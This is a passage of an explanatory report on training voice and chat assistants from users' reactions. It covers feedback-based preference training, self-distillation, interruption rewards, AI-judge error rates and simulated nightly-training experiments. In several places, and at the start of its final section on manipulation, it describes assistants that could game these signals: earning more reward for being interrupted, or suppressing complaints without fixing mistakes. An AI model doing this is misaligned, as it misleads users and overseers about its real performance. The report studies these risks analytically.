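The researchers used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in more than a million typed ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and gave some feedback. Another 4.8% repeated a request without adding anything, and 1.3% expressed approval. After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83% of messages. This feedback category is broad and includes requests such as "Could you provide more details?", so it does not measure how often people complain.

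The method turns these messages into training examples in four steps:

1. Find a message in which the user tries again with feedback.
2. Give a language model the earlier answer and the user's message, and have it revise the answer.
3. Discard the revision if a reward model scores it below the original, and filter out other poor examples. Without this filtering, most of the improvement disappears.
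4. Train the model to prefer the revision to the original.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on pairs of answers without running a separate reward model during training. Let *P* be the probability that the model gives to an answer, and *P*<sub>0</sub> the probability it gave before training. For each pair, the method calculates

*m* = β × [log(*P*(new) / *P*<sub>0</sub>(new)) − log(*P*(old) / *P*<sub>0</sub>(old))]

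and adjusts the model to increase 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>). This value starts at 0.5. If β is 1 and training makes the new answer twice as likely and the old one half as likely, it rises to 0.8. The number β controls how far training moves the model from its starting point.

A language model also summarises each user's preferences from their past conversations, and the training input includes this summary. If the method worked on music requests, the trained model could learn that a listener with a history of Taylor Swift songs who asks for "Fearless" probably means hers, without learning to interpret everyone's request that way.

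#### How much the feedback contributed

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on conversations from 1,268 users. For comparison, they trained another copy on new answers that the model wrote without seeing the old answer or the feedback. The first column of results shows how often OpenAI's o3 model chose each version's answers over ChatGPT's original ones, on conversations not used in training. The other two columns show results on standard tests of general helpfulness.

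| Model | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Trained on answers written without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Trained on answers revised with feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Most of the gain did not require the users' feedback. On the users' own conversations, training without feedback added 13.8 percentage points, and using feedback added another 5.7. On the standard tests, feedback added about one point or less. This makes sense because a user's comment should help most with that user's own kind of request. Ten people who compared answers preferred the feedback-trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but they did not compare it with the version trained without feedback.

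The feedback may have helped less than it could have because it did not always match the answer it was paired with. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced its answers with Llama's but kept the users' messages. A user's complaint about a mistake in ChatGPT's answer could therefore follow a Llama answer that did not contain that mistake. An assistant that learned from its own conversations would not have this problem.

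In a separate experiment, simulated users commented on 10,000 incorrect maths solutions. They pointed out the error without correcting it, for example "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The comments were unusually reliable because human annotators had already marked the correct and incorrect steps. Still, the result shows that feedback can be useful without giving the right answer, as long as it identifies where the error is.

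### Comparing probabilities with and without the complaint

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, describes a method called self-distillation, which needs neither a score nor a rewritten answer. Distillation normally trains one model to match another model's probabilities. In self-distillation, both are copies of the same model, but one also receives the user's next message.

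Suppose *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th token of the answer, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The training signal for that token is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = log P(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*, *o*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>i−1</sub>) − log P(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>i−1</sub>)

If the user's message makes a token more likely, *A*<sub>i</sub> is positive and training reinforces the token. If the message makes it less likely, *A*<sub>i</sub> is negative and training discourages it.

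In the earlier yes-or-no example, the user asks whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet.", and the user objects to the extra words. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | *A*<sub>i</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| Comma | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
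| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Most of the blame falls on the comma, where the answer should have ended. The later words get less because they follow naturally once the model has started a sentence. A penalty of −1 for the whole answer would also have discouraged "YES", which was fine. Self-distillation therefore assigns some of the credit within an answer, which a single score cannot do.

Many follow-up messages are unrelated to the previous answer. For example, a user asks for an email to a colleague and then writes "What is 27\*4?" The new question barely changes the probability of any word in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

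#### Gains and one loss

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 typed ChatGPT conversations from a collection chosen because they seemed to contain feedback. The conversations included about 50,000 answers with a follow-up message. The table shows the models' scores before and after training. The tests cover general helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2), following precise instructions (IFEval), hard maths and coding problems, creative writing (both from ArenaHard-v2) and knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

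| Model | Helpfulness | Instructions | Maths and coding | Creative writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

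The only loss larger than 0.1 points was Qwen3-4B's drop from 9.0 to 7.8 in maths and coding. The same model had the largest gain in helpfulness, so there seems to have been a trade-off between the two. The researchers suggest that smaller models interpret follow-up messages less reliably. Many of the other gains are under one point and would matter little to a user.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's answers in the same conversations, its helpfulness score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the models' improvement did not come from copying ChatGPT.

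The method can also adapt to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, Qwen3-4B's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. These conditions were generous because the simulated user commented on every answer and only on its style, and the model that played the user also judged the results.

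### Preference training from spoken conversations

Kyutai, the lab that developed Moshi, has trained a full-duplex model on conversations with the public. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) let people talk to Moshi about any topic, then built more than 150,000 pairs of worse and better replies from the recordings.

For privacy, the researchers transcribed the users' speech, noted when each word was spoken, and deleted the audio. A language model, Mistral Large 2, then scored Moshi's replies for qualities such as accuracy, safety and helpfulness, and wrote better replies where the content was poor. If Moshi had spoken too early, the better version waited for the user to finish. The researchers then used synthetic voices to turn the transcripts back into speech with the original timing, and trained Moshi with a version of direct preference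 optimisation.

Of the 154,301 pairs with different preceding conversations, 57% concerned only timing, 20% only content and 23% both. The table shows how different kinds of pairs affected Moshi. Its last column is the average number of words before a pause.

| Training pairs | Spoken questions answered correctly | Safety score | Words before a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 70.9 | 21 |
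| Moshi's content was poor | 36.7% | 67.7 | 27 |
| Moshi cut the user off | 37.2% | 70.1 | 26 |
| Moshi failed to answer in time | 39.4% | 77.2 | 89 |
| Final mixture | 39.2% | 77.8 | 51 |

The examples of unwanted silence produced most of the improvement, but they also made Moshi talk for much longer. In conversations of about 30 seconds, annotators who read the transcripts rated the trained model higher for coherence, engagement and helpfulness. The results were mixed in longer conversations.

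Wu and colleagues point out that their recordings are rich in users' reactions, but their method makes little use of them and trains Moshi mainly on Mistral's judgments of its replies. They instructed Mistral to judge each reply by the turns before it, so a user's "no, that's wrong" immediately afterward should not have counted. A later complaint might still have influenced some scores, because the scoring prompt included the dialogue as well as the turns to judge. The "interruption" category covered Moshi talking over the user, not the reverse. When Mistral wrote a better reply, it received only the conversation up to the faulty one and its own earlier criticism.

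The researchers could test the value of users' reactions by comparing the judge's results with and without what the user said next. Because the audio was deleted, this test could include only the user's words, not their tone of voice.

### Teaching speech models when to stop

More recent studies use reinforcement learning to teach full-duplex models when to speak. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with recordings of people talking to each other. Its method, DuplexPO, selects short stretches in which someone takes a turn, says "mm-hm" or interrupts. The model takes the place of one speaker and produces several possible continuations, and a formula scores their timing.

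If the other speaker breaks in, the model loses reward for continuing to talk beyond a short allowance. Training then compares each continuation's reward *r* with the average μ and standard deviation σ for the same stretch:

advantage = (*r* − μ) / σ

Continuations with above-average scores become more likely. Because training covers only these short stretches, it mostly leaves the content of the model's answers alone.

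In a test with hesitant speakers, the model gave up its turn before the user resumed in 100% of cases, up from 65%. Its scores on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions also rose slightly. Only imitating the recorded conversations worked much less well. On one set of phone conversations, imitation reduced the share of turns the model ended in time from 92% to 79%, while DuplexPO raised it to 99%.

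These are useful skills, but the speakers in the recordings were not reacting to the model. The timing formula gives the same score for stopping after "no, that's wrong" as after "oh, that reminds me". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can miss the user's intent.

#### When the simulated user can answer back

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CharDuplex*, trained a speech model to play characters in conversation with a simulated user. The simulator, a language model, receives only the part of an answer that would already have been audible, and can interrupt. If the speech model takes *d* seconds to fall silent, it earns

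max(0, 1 − *d*/0.64)

When a user interrupts, the model receives a reward of 0.75 if it stops speaking after 0.16 seconds and zero if it stops after 0.64 seconds or more. If it doesn't stop while the user is interrupting, the reward is −1. Language models also score the whole conversation for relevance and for whether the model stays in character, so ignoring a correction could reduce the reward.

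However, the reward doesn't penalize the model for causing the interruption, even though an interruption can be a sign that something went wrong. A conversation without interruptions scores zero on the stopping reward, while one in which the model is interrupted and stops quickly can score almost 1. All else being equal, the model earns more reward when it is interrupted, though the relevance score may counteract this.

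*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026) addresses corrections more directly, describing synthetic dialogues in which the assistant continues its sentence unchanged while the user tries to correct it. These dialogues illustrate the serious error of ignoring a correction, rather than the earlier mistake that made the correction necessary.

Other work on speech models uses signals other than users' objections. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* combines AI-based rewards for meaning, sound quality and consistent emotion. Compared with a standard reinforcement learning method, *HiPLEX* (2026) reduces how often two models speak during a user's pauses and backchannels. After an interruption, one model responded faster and the other more slowly. In *moshika rl seamless*, a description of a retrained version of Moshi, Ohashi,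 Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) note that each additional aspect of conversation needs its own hand-written reward rules, which makes this approach hard to extend.

#### Does any model learn from interruptions as complaints?

None of these full-duplex models learns by treating real users' interruptions as evidence that its answer was wrong. Shi and Yu's policy treated interruptions as complaints, but only in simulation.

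| Study | Who interrupts | What training rewards | Is an interruption a complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Yu | Simulated callers, using behaviour from real calls | Task success and calm callers | Yes, but the separate penalty had no significant effect |
| Wu and colleagues | Real users of Moshi | Replies that an AI judge or a timing check favours | No |
| Li and colleagues | People talking to each other | Well-timed speech and silence | No |
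| *CharDuplex* | A simulated user | Quick stops, relevance and staying in character | No |

Hu and colleagues' training on recorded interjections, described earlier, also belongs with the studies of timing. Amazon has treated real interruptions as signs of dissatisfaction, but it used them to find faulty requests in Alexa's older chain of components. The missing step for newer speech models is to connect an interruption with the part of the answer that caused it.

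### What a bare "no!" leaves out

Even a perfectly detected objection may contain too little information to learn from. Suppose an assistant has *N* equally likely answers to choose from and exactly one is right. A "no!" leaves *N* − 1 possibilities, and a full correction leaves one. Measured in bits, where one bit halves the possibilities, the information in each is

"no!" = log<sub>2</sub>(*N* / (*N* − 1))

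full correction = log<sub>2</sub>(*N*)

| Possible answers | Information in "no!" | Information in a full correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.001 bits | 10 bits |

If only Pink Floyd and Taylor Swift had recorded songs called "Fearless", "no!" would be as informative as the singer's name. For an open question with thousands of possible answers, it gives almost no information about which answer would be better. The calculation also assumes that the user is objecting to the choice of answer. "No!" is even less informative if it could refer to the volume or the assistant's voice.

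Lee, Pyo and colleagues applied a similar idea when they designed simulated interruptions. They allowed a brief acknowledgement, such as "okay", only when the user wanted to save time, because the user cannot use it to correct the assistant or request a particular detail. A user who says only "no!" conveys rejection, but also doesn't say what they want instead.

The three training methods would handle this difference in different ways.

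| Method | "No!" | "No, the Taylor Swift one" |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical penalty | Makes Pink Floyd less likely | Has the same effect, because the name is lost |
| Rewritten answer | The model must guess another recording | The model can choose the right one |
| Self-distillation | Probably changes little | Makes "Pink Floyd" much less likely |

Self-distillation is poorly suited to a bare "no!" because the copy of the model that reads the user's reply also receives the original request, but not the complete answer that the user rejected. It can work out from the reply "Taylor Swift" that "Pink Floyd" was wrong, but it cannot tell from "no!" which song the user rejected. The numerical penalty is the crudest of the three methods, but it loses the least when the user gives no reason.

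A worded correction can be useful without containing the full answer. The simulated users who wrote "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" left the model to work out the correct step itself. In speech, a user could say "no, the singer" to tell the assistant to reconsider the singer but not the song title.

When a user interrupts a speech model to correct it, the correction applies only to the part of the answer the user heard. A self-distillation system that scored every generated word could also discourage the words the user never heard, so engineers would need to remove those words before training.

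## Measuring how reliable the signal is and keeping false lessons out

Every method of training on users' reactions passes the errors in those reactions on to the model. Before using one, a company needs to know how often users object to bad answers, how often they seem to object to good ones, and how much harm these errors do in training. The arithmetic below applies to any kind of feedback. Most of the experiments used typed conversations and simulated users, so they show what can go wrong with spoken feedback but not how often.

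### What an interruption rate measures

Suppose a share *p* of an assistant's answers is bad. The system records an interruption during a share *s* of the bad answers and a share *f* of the good ones. The overall interruption rate is

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

which gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which corrects for test errors when estimating how common a disease is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers.

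Suppose users interrupt version A of an assistant during 14% of its answers and version B during 10%. The last column is the share of interruptions that fall on good answers, *f*(1 − *p*)/*q*.

| Version | Interruption rate *q* | *s* | *f* | Bad answers *p* | Interruptions of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 20% | 29% |
| B | 10% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 11% | 44% |
| A, if its answers are longer | 14% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10% | 64% |

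If the error rates are equal, A gives almost twice as many bad answers as B. But if A's longer answers raise its *f* to 0.10, A gives slightly fewer bad answers than B. If engineers treated every interruption of A as a complaint about a bad answer when labeling training data, 29% of the labels would be wrong with equal error rates and 64% with the higher *f*.

Longer answers could easily have this effect, because they leave more time for a cough or a voice on television to be mistaken for an interruption. If each second of a good answer has a 0.5% chance of a false interruption, *f* is about 5% for a ten-second answer (1 − 0.995<sup>10</sup>) and 10% for a 21-second one. Users who interrupt good answers because they have heard enough would raise *f* further. *f* also depends on the detector. Only 11% of triggers on Alibaba's phone lines were real interruptions.

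*s*, the share of bad answers that lead to a detected objection, is well below 1, because the user has to notice the bad answer and speak up, and the system has to detect the objection. If users notice 70% of bad answers and object to 80% of those, and the detector catches 90% of the objections, *s* is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.5. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers of voice applications, warns that when an application confirms a choice only in passing, users may miss an error, be unsure how to correct it, or be reluctant to do so. Litman and colleagues cite earlier research in which users became confused about how to respond when a system presented wrong information as correct.

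A low interruption rate is weak evidence that the answers are good. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that found only about a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with transaction agents. Without separate human checks, a 0% failure rate from such a judge doesn't show how high the true rate could be, because the judge would also report 0% if it missed every failure.

#### When the correction makes things worse

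Engineers can estimate *s* and *f* from a sample of answers that people have checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to do this for AI judges and how to calculate a confidence interval that reflects the size of the sample. The formula divides by *s* − *f*, so an error in *q* causes a larger error in *p* as the two rates get closer. With 1,000 answers and an interruption rate of 14%, the typical sampling error in *q* is 1.1 percentage points. The resulting error in *p* is 2.4 points if *s* − *f* is 0.45, and 11 points if it is 0.10.

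Using the same *s* and *f* for two versions can also reverse their ranking. Fiedler (2026) found this with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, where two language models answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an AI judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' grades with the same *s* and *f* widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, for which *s* − *f* was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

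Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the 95% interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method that relies more on the human-checked answers when the judge is poor correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of about 15 points was too high. When a signal is this weak, a company needs more human labels rather than a better formula.

A scorer with high overall accuracy can still distort a comparison between conditions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested an automatic scorer that detects unsupported claims in typed answers to questions about invented films, cities and scientists. Its overall F1 score was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how the prompt was worded. On 300 matched cases, one kind of pressure raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according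 to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, an increase that could have been chance.

The reference labels came from another language model, and each false-positive rate is based on fewer than 40 answers, so the true range may be narrower. Still, the 300 matched cases show how a scorer that seems accurate can exaggerate a difference. An interruption detector could likewise exaggerate the difference between two versions of an assistant if one spoke more slowly or paused more often.

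### Is typed feedback too noisy for training?

Two research groups have reached different conclusions about typed complaints. Liu and colleagues at New York University (a different Liu from the Alexa studies) concluded that these complaints help researchers understand users but are a noisy signal for training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the complaints are useful and that AI judges often miss the improvement they bring.

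Liu and colleagues used conversations from LMSYS, where people mostly tested and compared models, and WildChat, where people used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. They labelled every user turn in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

From each collection, they then took 1,000 answers that had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one using the old answer and the complaint, and the other using only the original request. A reward model compared the two. On LMSYS, it preferred the version written with the complaint 48% of the time when it could read the complaint, and 19% when it could not.

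Finally, they trained two small models on 20,000 replacements of each kind. The table compares training on replacements written without the complaint and with it. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users.

| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench, without → with | WildBench, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
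| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and worsened them in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow detailed instructions less closely.

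Some of the noise may have come from the automatic detector of feedback, not from the users. In the fully labelled conversations, the detector found only 36% of the turns with feedback, and 61% of the turns it flagged contained feedback. A better detector might have produced better training data from the same users.

#### Do AI judges miss the repair?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the same idea without training a model. They had two models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, once with the user's complaint and once without it. An AI judge checked whether each revision addressed the complaint. Separately, the judge chose the better of the two revisions without reading the complaint.

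| Result on real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without the complaint addressed it | 70% | 26% |
| Revision with the complaint addressed it | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint | 33% | 35% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55% | 52% |
| Judge chose correctly when only the revision made with the complaint addressed it | 34% | 54% |

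The judge usually preferred the revisions made without the complaint, although they fixed the user's problem less often. Without a specific complaint, the models made more changes to style, and the judge seems to have favoured these. In the tests with planted errors, the judge preferred the original answer 97–99% of the time when the error was the only difference, so it could recognise the errors in a direct comparison.

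The judges were also less reliable on errors that the models could not fix alone, which is where user feedback is most useful. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time on problems it could fix without feedback, but 72% on problems it could fix only with feedback.

The results on real conversations are less certain than those on planted errors. A human annotator and the AI judge agreed well on whether a revision had fixed a planted error (0.81 out of 1, allowing for chance), but poorly on whether it had addressed a real complaint (0.24). The complaint test also favours feedback, because a revision that gives users what they asked for counts as a success even when the users were wrong.

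Don-Yehiya and colleagues' findings weaken Liu and colleagues' comparison of replacement answers, especially the 19% figure, because that reward model could not read the complaint either. They do less to explain the WildBench losses, because those scores come from new questions, where there was no earlier complaint to miss. An AI judge that favours style could still have affected those scores. The two studies are compatible if a complaint usually helps a model fix the answer it refers to but training on many complaints does not reliably improve answers to other requests. Neither study tested speech.

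### Learning from polite users

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied assistants that train on users' reactions every night for weeks. The experiments cover 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. In most of them, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, did 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each night the assistant trained on the attempts that seemed to have gone well, so a false lesson here is usually a failure that the system mistook for a success.

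Kongsilp compared several ways of choosing the lessons. The scores are averages out of 100 on 50 test tasks after 14 days, usually from five lives.

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Simulated user | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | Plain-spoken | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | Plain-spoken | 42 |
| The assistant's own judgement | Not heard | 27 |
| The assistant's own judgement, with the user's comment | Plain-spoken | 23 |
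| No training | Plain-spoken | 14 |
| A separate model that scored the reaction | Realistic | 23 |
| A separate model that could first decide the reaction was unclear | Realistic | 45 |

Assistants that judged their own work improved for about a week and then got worse. In five runs, each a year long, the assistant also heard the user's comments, and the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. One assistant trained on true outcomes for a year scored 61 at the end, so nightly training alone did not cause the decline.

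The realistic users sometimes gave up politely. In one task, the assistant failed to buy a pair of loafers, and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The scoring model gave this reaction full marks with 92% confidence, and the failed attempt became a lesson. In three of the five lives with this model, the assistant learned from between one and three such reactions on the first night and stopped buying anything, so its score fell to between 0 and 3. The other two lives scored 55 and 57.

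#### A reader that can abstain

Kongsilp then built a reader that works in two steps. It first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort do not count, and the assistant learns nothing from them. The reader classifies the verdict as good or bad only if it is clear. It also abstains when its confidence at either step is too low.

On 2,622 recorded reactions, the new reader mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier one. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, such as "OK, that works" (59%, compared with 70%). Four of its five lives scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the 63 for training on true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

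By day 60, the four successful lives had dropped to between 9 and 22, about the same as assistants that judged themselves. No more than 10% of their lessons were failures, but they had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for assistants trained on true outcomes. Having so few lessons may have caused the drop. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting training on true outcomes to two lessons a day.

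Across 97 lives, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, because an assistant that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test, since all the assistants started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 lives that used a separate reader, the assistant learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven lives ended with scores of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and in that life the assistant never learned from anything.

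#### When customers cannot see the outcome

Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database. In one case, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, the agent failed to do it, and the customer replied "C'est parfait." The reader correctly recognised the thanks as sincere, and so the failure became a lesson.

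About 80% of the lessons from customers' reactions were failures of this kind. Over 30 days of training on them, a 1.7-billion-parameter agent's completion rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, from 23% to 13%, so false lessons do not account for the whole loss. There was no untrained agent for comparison. The contrast was clearest on airline tasks, where training on true outcomes raised success from 28% to 35% and training on reactions lowered it from 25% to 2%. A smaller agent learned less from the reactions and changed less.

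These experiments show how quickly a few false lessons can ruin a small model, but the rates may not apply to real assistants. Every user was simulated, and Kongsilp chose how often the shoppers were polite, silent or critical. The instructions for building the two-question reader also included an example almost identical to the failure the reader was meant to fix. A large model trained on thousands of lessons a night would probably be less sensitive to any one lesson.

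### Misread reactions and mistaken users

The loafers and flights cases produced similar false lessons for different reasons. The shopper knew that the purchase had failed, but the reader misunderstood the reply, which is an error a better reader can help with. In the flights case, the reader understood the reply correctly and the customer was mistaken, so catching the error requires checking what actually happened.

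| Reaction | Source of the error | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The user coughs, and the system records an objection | Misread reaction | A better interruption detector |
| "Thanks for trying" counts as praise | Misread reaction | A reader that abstains |
| The customer thanks the agent for a cancellation that never happened | Mistaken user | A check of the booking |
| The user rejects a correct fact | Mistaken user | A check against a reliable source |

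Some users' feedback accurately reflects what they wanted but is a poor guide to how an assistant should behave. *WildReward* (2026) notes that people often respond negatively when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Liu and colleagues found that some users in LMSYS praised models for complying with harmful requests. Training on such feedback would teach a model to refuse less often, even if a system interpreted every word correctly.

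An outside check can also mark an assistant down unfairly. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, studied a telephone service for finding restaurants in Cambridge. In one of their examples, a participant was supposed to get a restaurant's phone number and address but asked only for the number. The system did everything the participant asked, and the participant called the conversation a success, but the automatic check marked it as a failure because the address was missing.

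Earlier researchers dealt with conflicts between the user's rating and the automatic check by training only on conversations where the two agreed. Su and colleagues point out that this wastes data and requires knowing the user's goal in advance, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

Spoken feedback should therefore be most reliable when users can judge the result immediately, as when they ask for the song "Fearless" and hear what plays. Someone upstairs who asks an assistant to lock the back door, or someone who asks it to explain a tax rule, may not be able to tell whether it got the task right. They may then thank it for a failure or correct it when it is right.

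### A test before training on spoken reactions

None of the studies above tested a speech assistant in all the ways that matter here, but together they suggest how a company could run such a test.

#### Label a sample of speech

The company first decides what counts as a bad answer, then draws a random sample of recorded sessions from each version of the assistant, with users' consent. The sample has to include answers that nobody interrupted, because *s* depends on how many bad answers passed without an objection. A separate set of difficult cases is useful for finding failures but gives misleading error rates. In Crayton's study, 67% of the answers flagged under one prompt were real errors when the sample was weighted towards hard cases, compared with 96% when it was balanced.

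Each session needs two sets of labels from different people. One group listens to the reaction and decides what the user meant. The other checks the assistant's answer and actions without hearing the reaction, so a confident complaint cannot influence the result. Comparing the system's interpretation with the first set shows how often it misread a reaction, and comparing the two sets shows how often users were mistaken. Neither group should know which version of the assistant it is judging.

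For longer requests, the second group should judge the whole task. In *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues describe a user who plans a weekend by asking about the weather, hotels and directions. When the assistant loses track of the conversation, the user has to repeat several requests. Each later answer might look fine by itself, but the user is probably dissatisfied with the conversation as a whole.

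#### Compare users and answer lengths

The company then calculates *s* and *f* separately for each version, for short and long answers, and for different groups of users. Suppose 20% of answers are bad in each of two groups and *f* is 0.05 for both, but the speech recogniser often misses the second group's corrections, so *s* is 0.50 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. The recorded interruption rate will be 14% for the first group and 9% for the second. If the company used the first group's *s* and *f* for the second group, it would estimate that about 9% of the second group's answers are bad, less than half the true figure.

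Detecting small differences requires large samples. By a standard calculation, the company would need roughly 430 good answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that *f* is 5% for one and 10% for the other. Testing several groups and answer lengths would multiply that number. If the sample is too small to estimate *s* and *f* for a group, the company cannot tell from interruptions alone how well the assistant serves those users.

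#### Limit the false lessons

As with detected interruptions, a large share of the lessons can be false even when the error rate is low. Suppose an assistant fails at 80 of 100 tasks. The reader mistakes 3% of the failures for successes and recognises 12% of the real successes, which is within the range Kongsilp measured. On average, it accepts 2.4 failures and 2.4 successes, so half the lessons are false. The company should therefore limit the share of accepted lessons that are false, and check a random sample of lessons against the true outcomes before each round of training.

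If annotators check 60 lessons and find no false ones, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the lessons are false. The acceptable share of false lessons depends on the model and the task. In Kongsilp's two-week experiments with separate readers, the ten lives in which fewer than 10% of the lessons were failures ended with scores of 34–60. Six of the nine lives with 45% or more ended at 3 or below. The first few rounds need the strictest checks, because one false lesson can make up much of the training data then.

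Abstaining reduces false lessons but also loses some good ones, so the company should also track how many good lessons the reader discards. Asking the user can recover some of them. Su and colleagues' telephone system predicted the probability that each conversation had succeeded and asked the caller to rate it only if the prediction was uncertain. For example, it might ask when the probability was between 15% and 85%. The system also allowed for mistakes in the callers' answers. The researchers report that this approach greatly reduced the number of ratings they needed.

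#### Judge the result by something else

In the last step, a trial, the company randomly assigns users to one of three assistants: the current one, one trained on users' reactions, and one given the same amount of training without those reactions. The third is necessary because extra training can help by itself, as it did in Meta's study of typed conversations.

Task completion, such as sending the payment to the right person, is a better measure of success than the interruption rate, which can fall without the answers improving. If the new assistant merely gave shorter answers, *f*, the share of good answers interrupted, might fall from 0.10 to 0.05. With 10% bad answers and *s*, the share of bad answers interrupted, at 0.50, the interruption rate would drop from 14% to 9.5%. Completion can be judged from records or by people who do not know which assistant they are judging.

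Where nobody can check the outcome directly, the company could ask a random sample of users or predict their satisfaction from other behaviour. Kiseleva and colleagues predicted users' satisfaction with a phone assistant with 81% accuracy when they included how users touched and scrolled the screen, and 71% when they used only clicks and requests. Because almost one in five of the better predictions was wrong, they need the same correction for errors as an interruption rate. A smart speaker without a screen would also provide less data for the prediction.

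The trial should also run for more than two weeks. On day 14, four of the five assistants trained with Kongsilp's abstaining reader were nearly as good as those trained on true outcomes, and their decline became clear only in the following weeks.

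## Manipulation by users and by the assistant itself

The errors measured so far were honest ones, such as a cough or a polite thank-you for a failed purchase. But a user can send false corrections on purpose to change how an assistant treats other people. An assistant trained to avoid complaints may also learn to prevent the complaints without preventing the mistakes. The evidence on both problems comes from typed chat, button votes, simulated users and small artificial worlds rather than spoken reactions, so it shows what could go wrong with speech but not how often.

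### False signals from users

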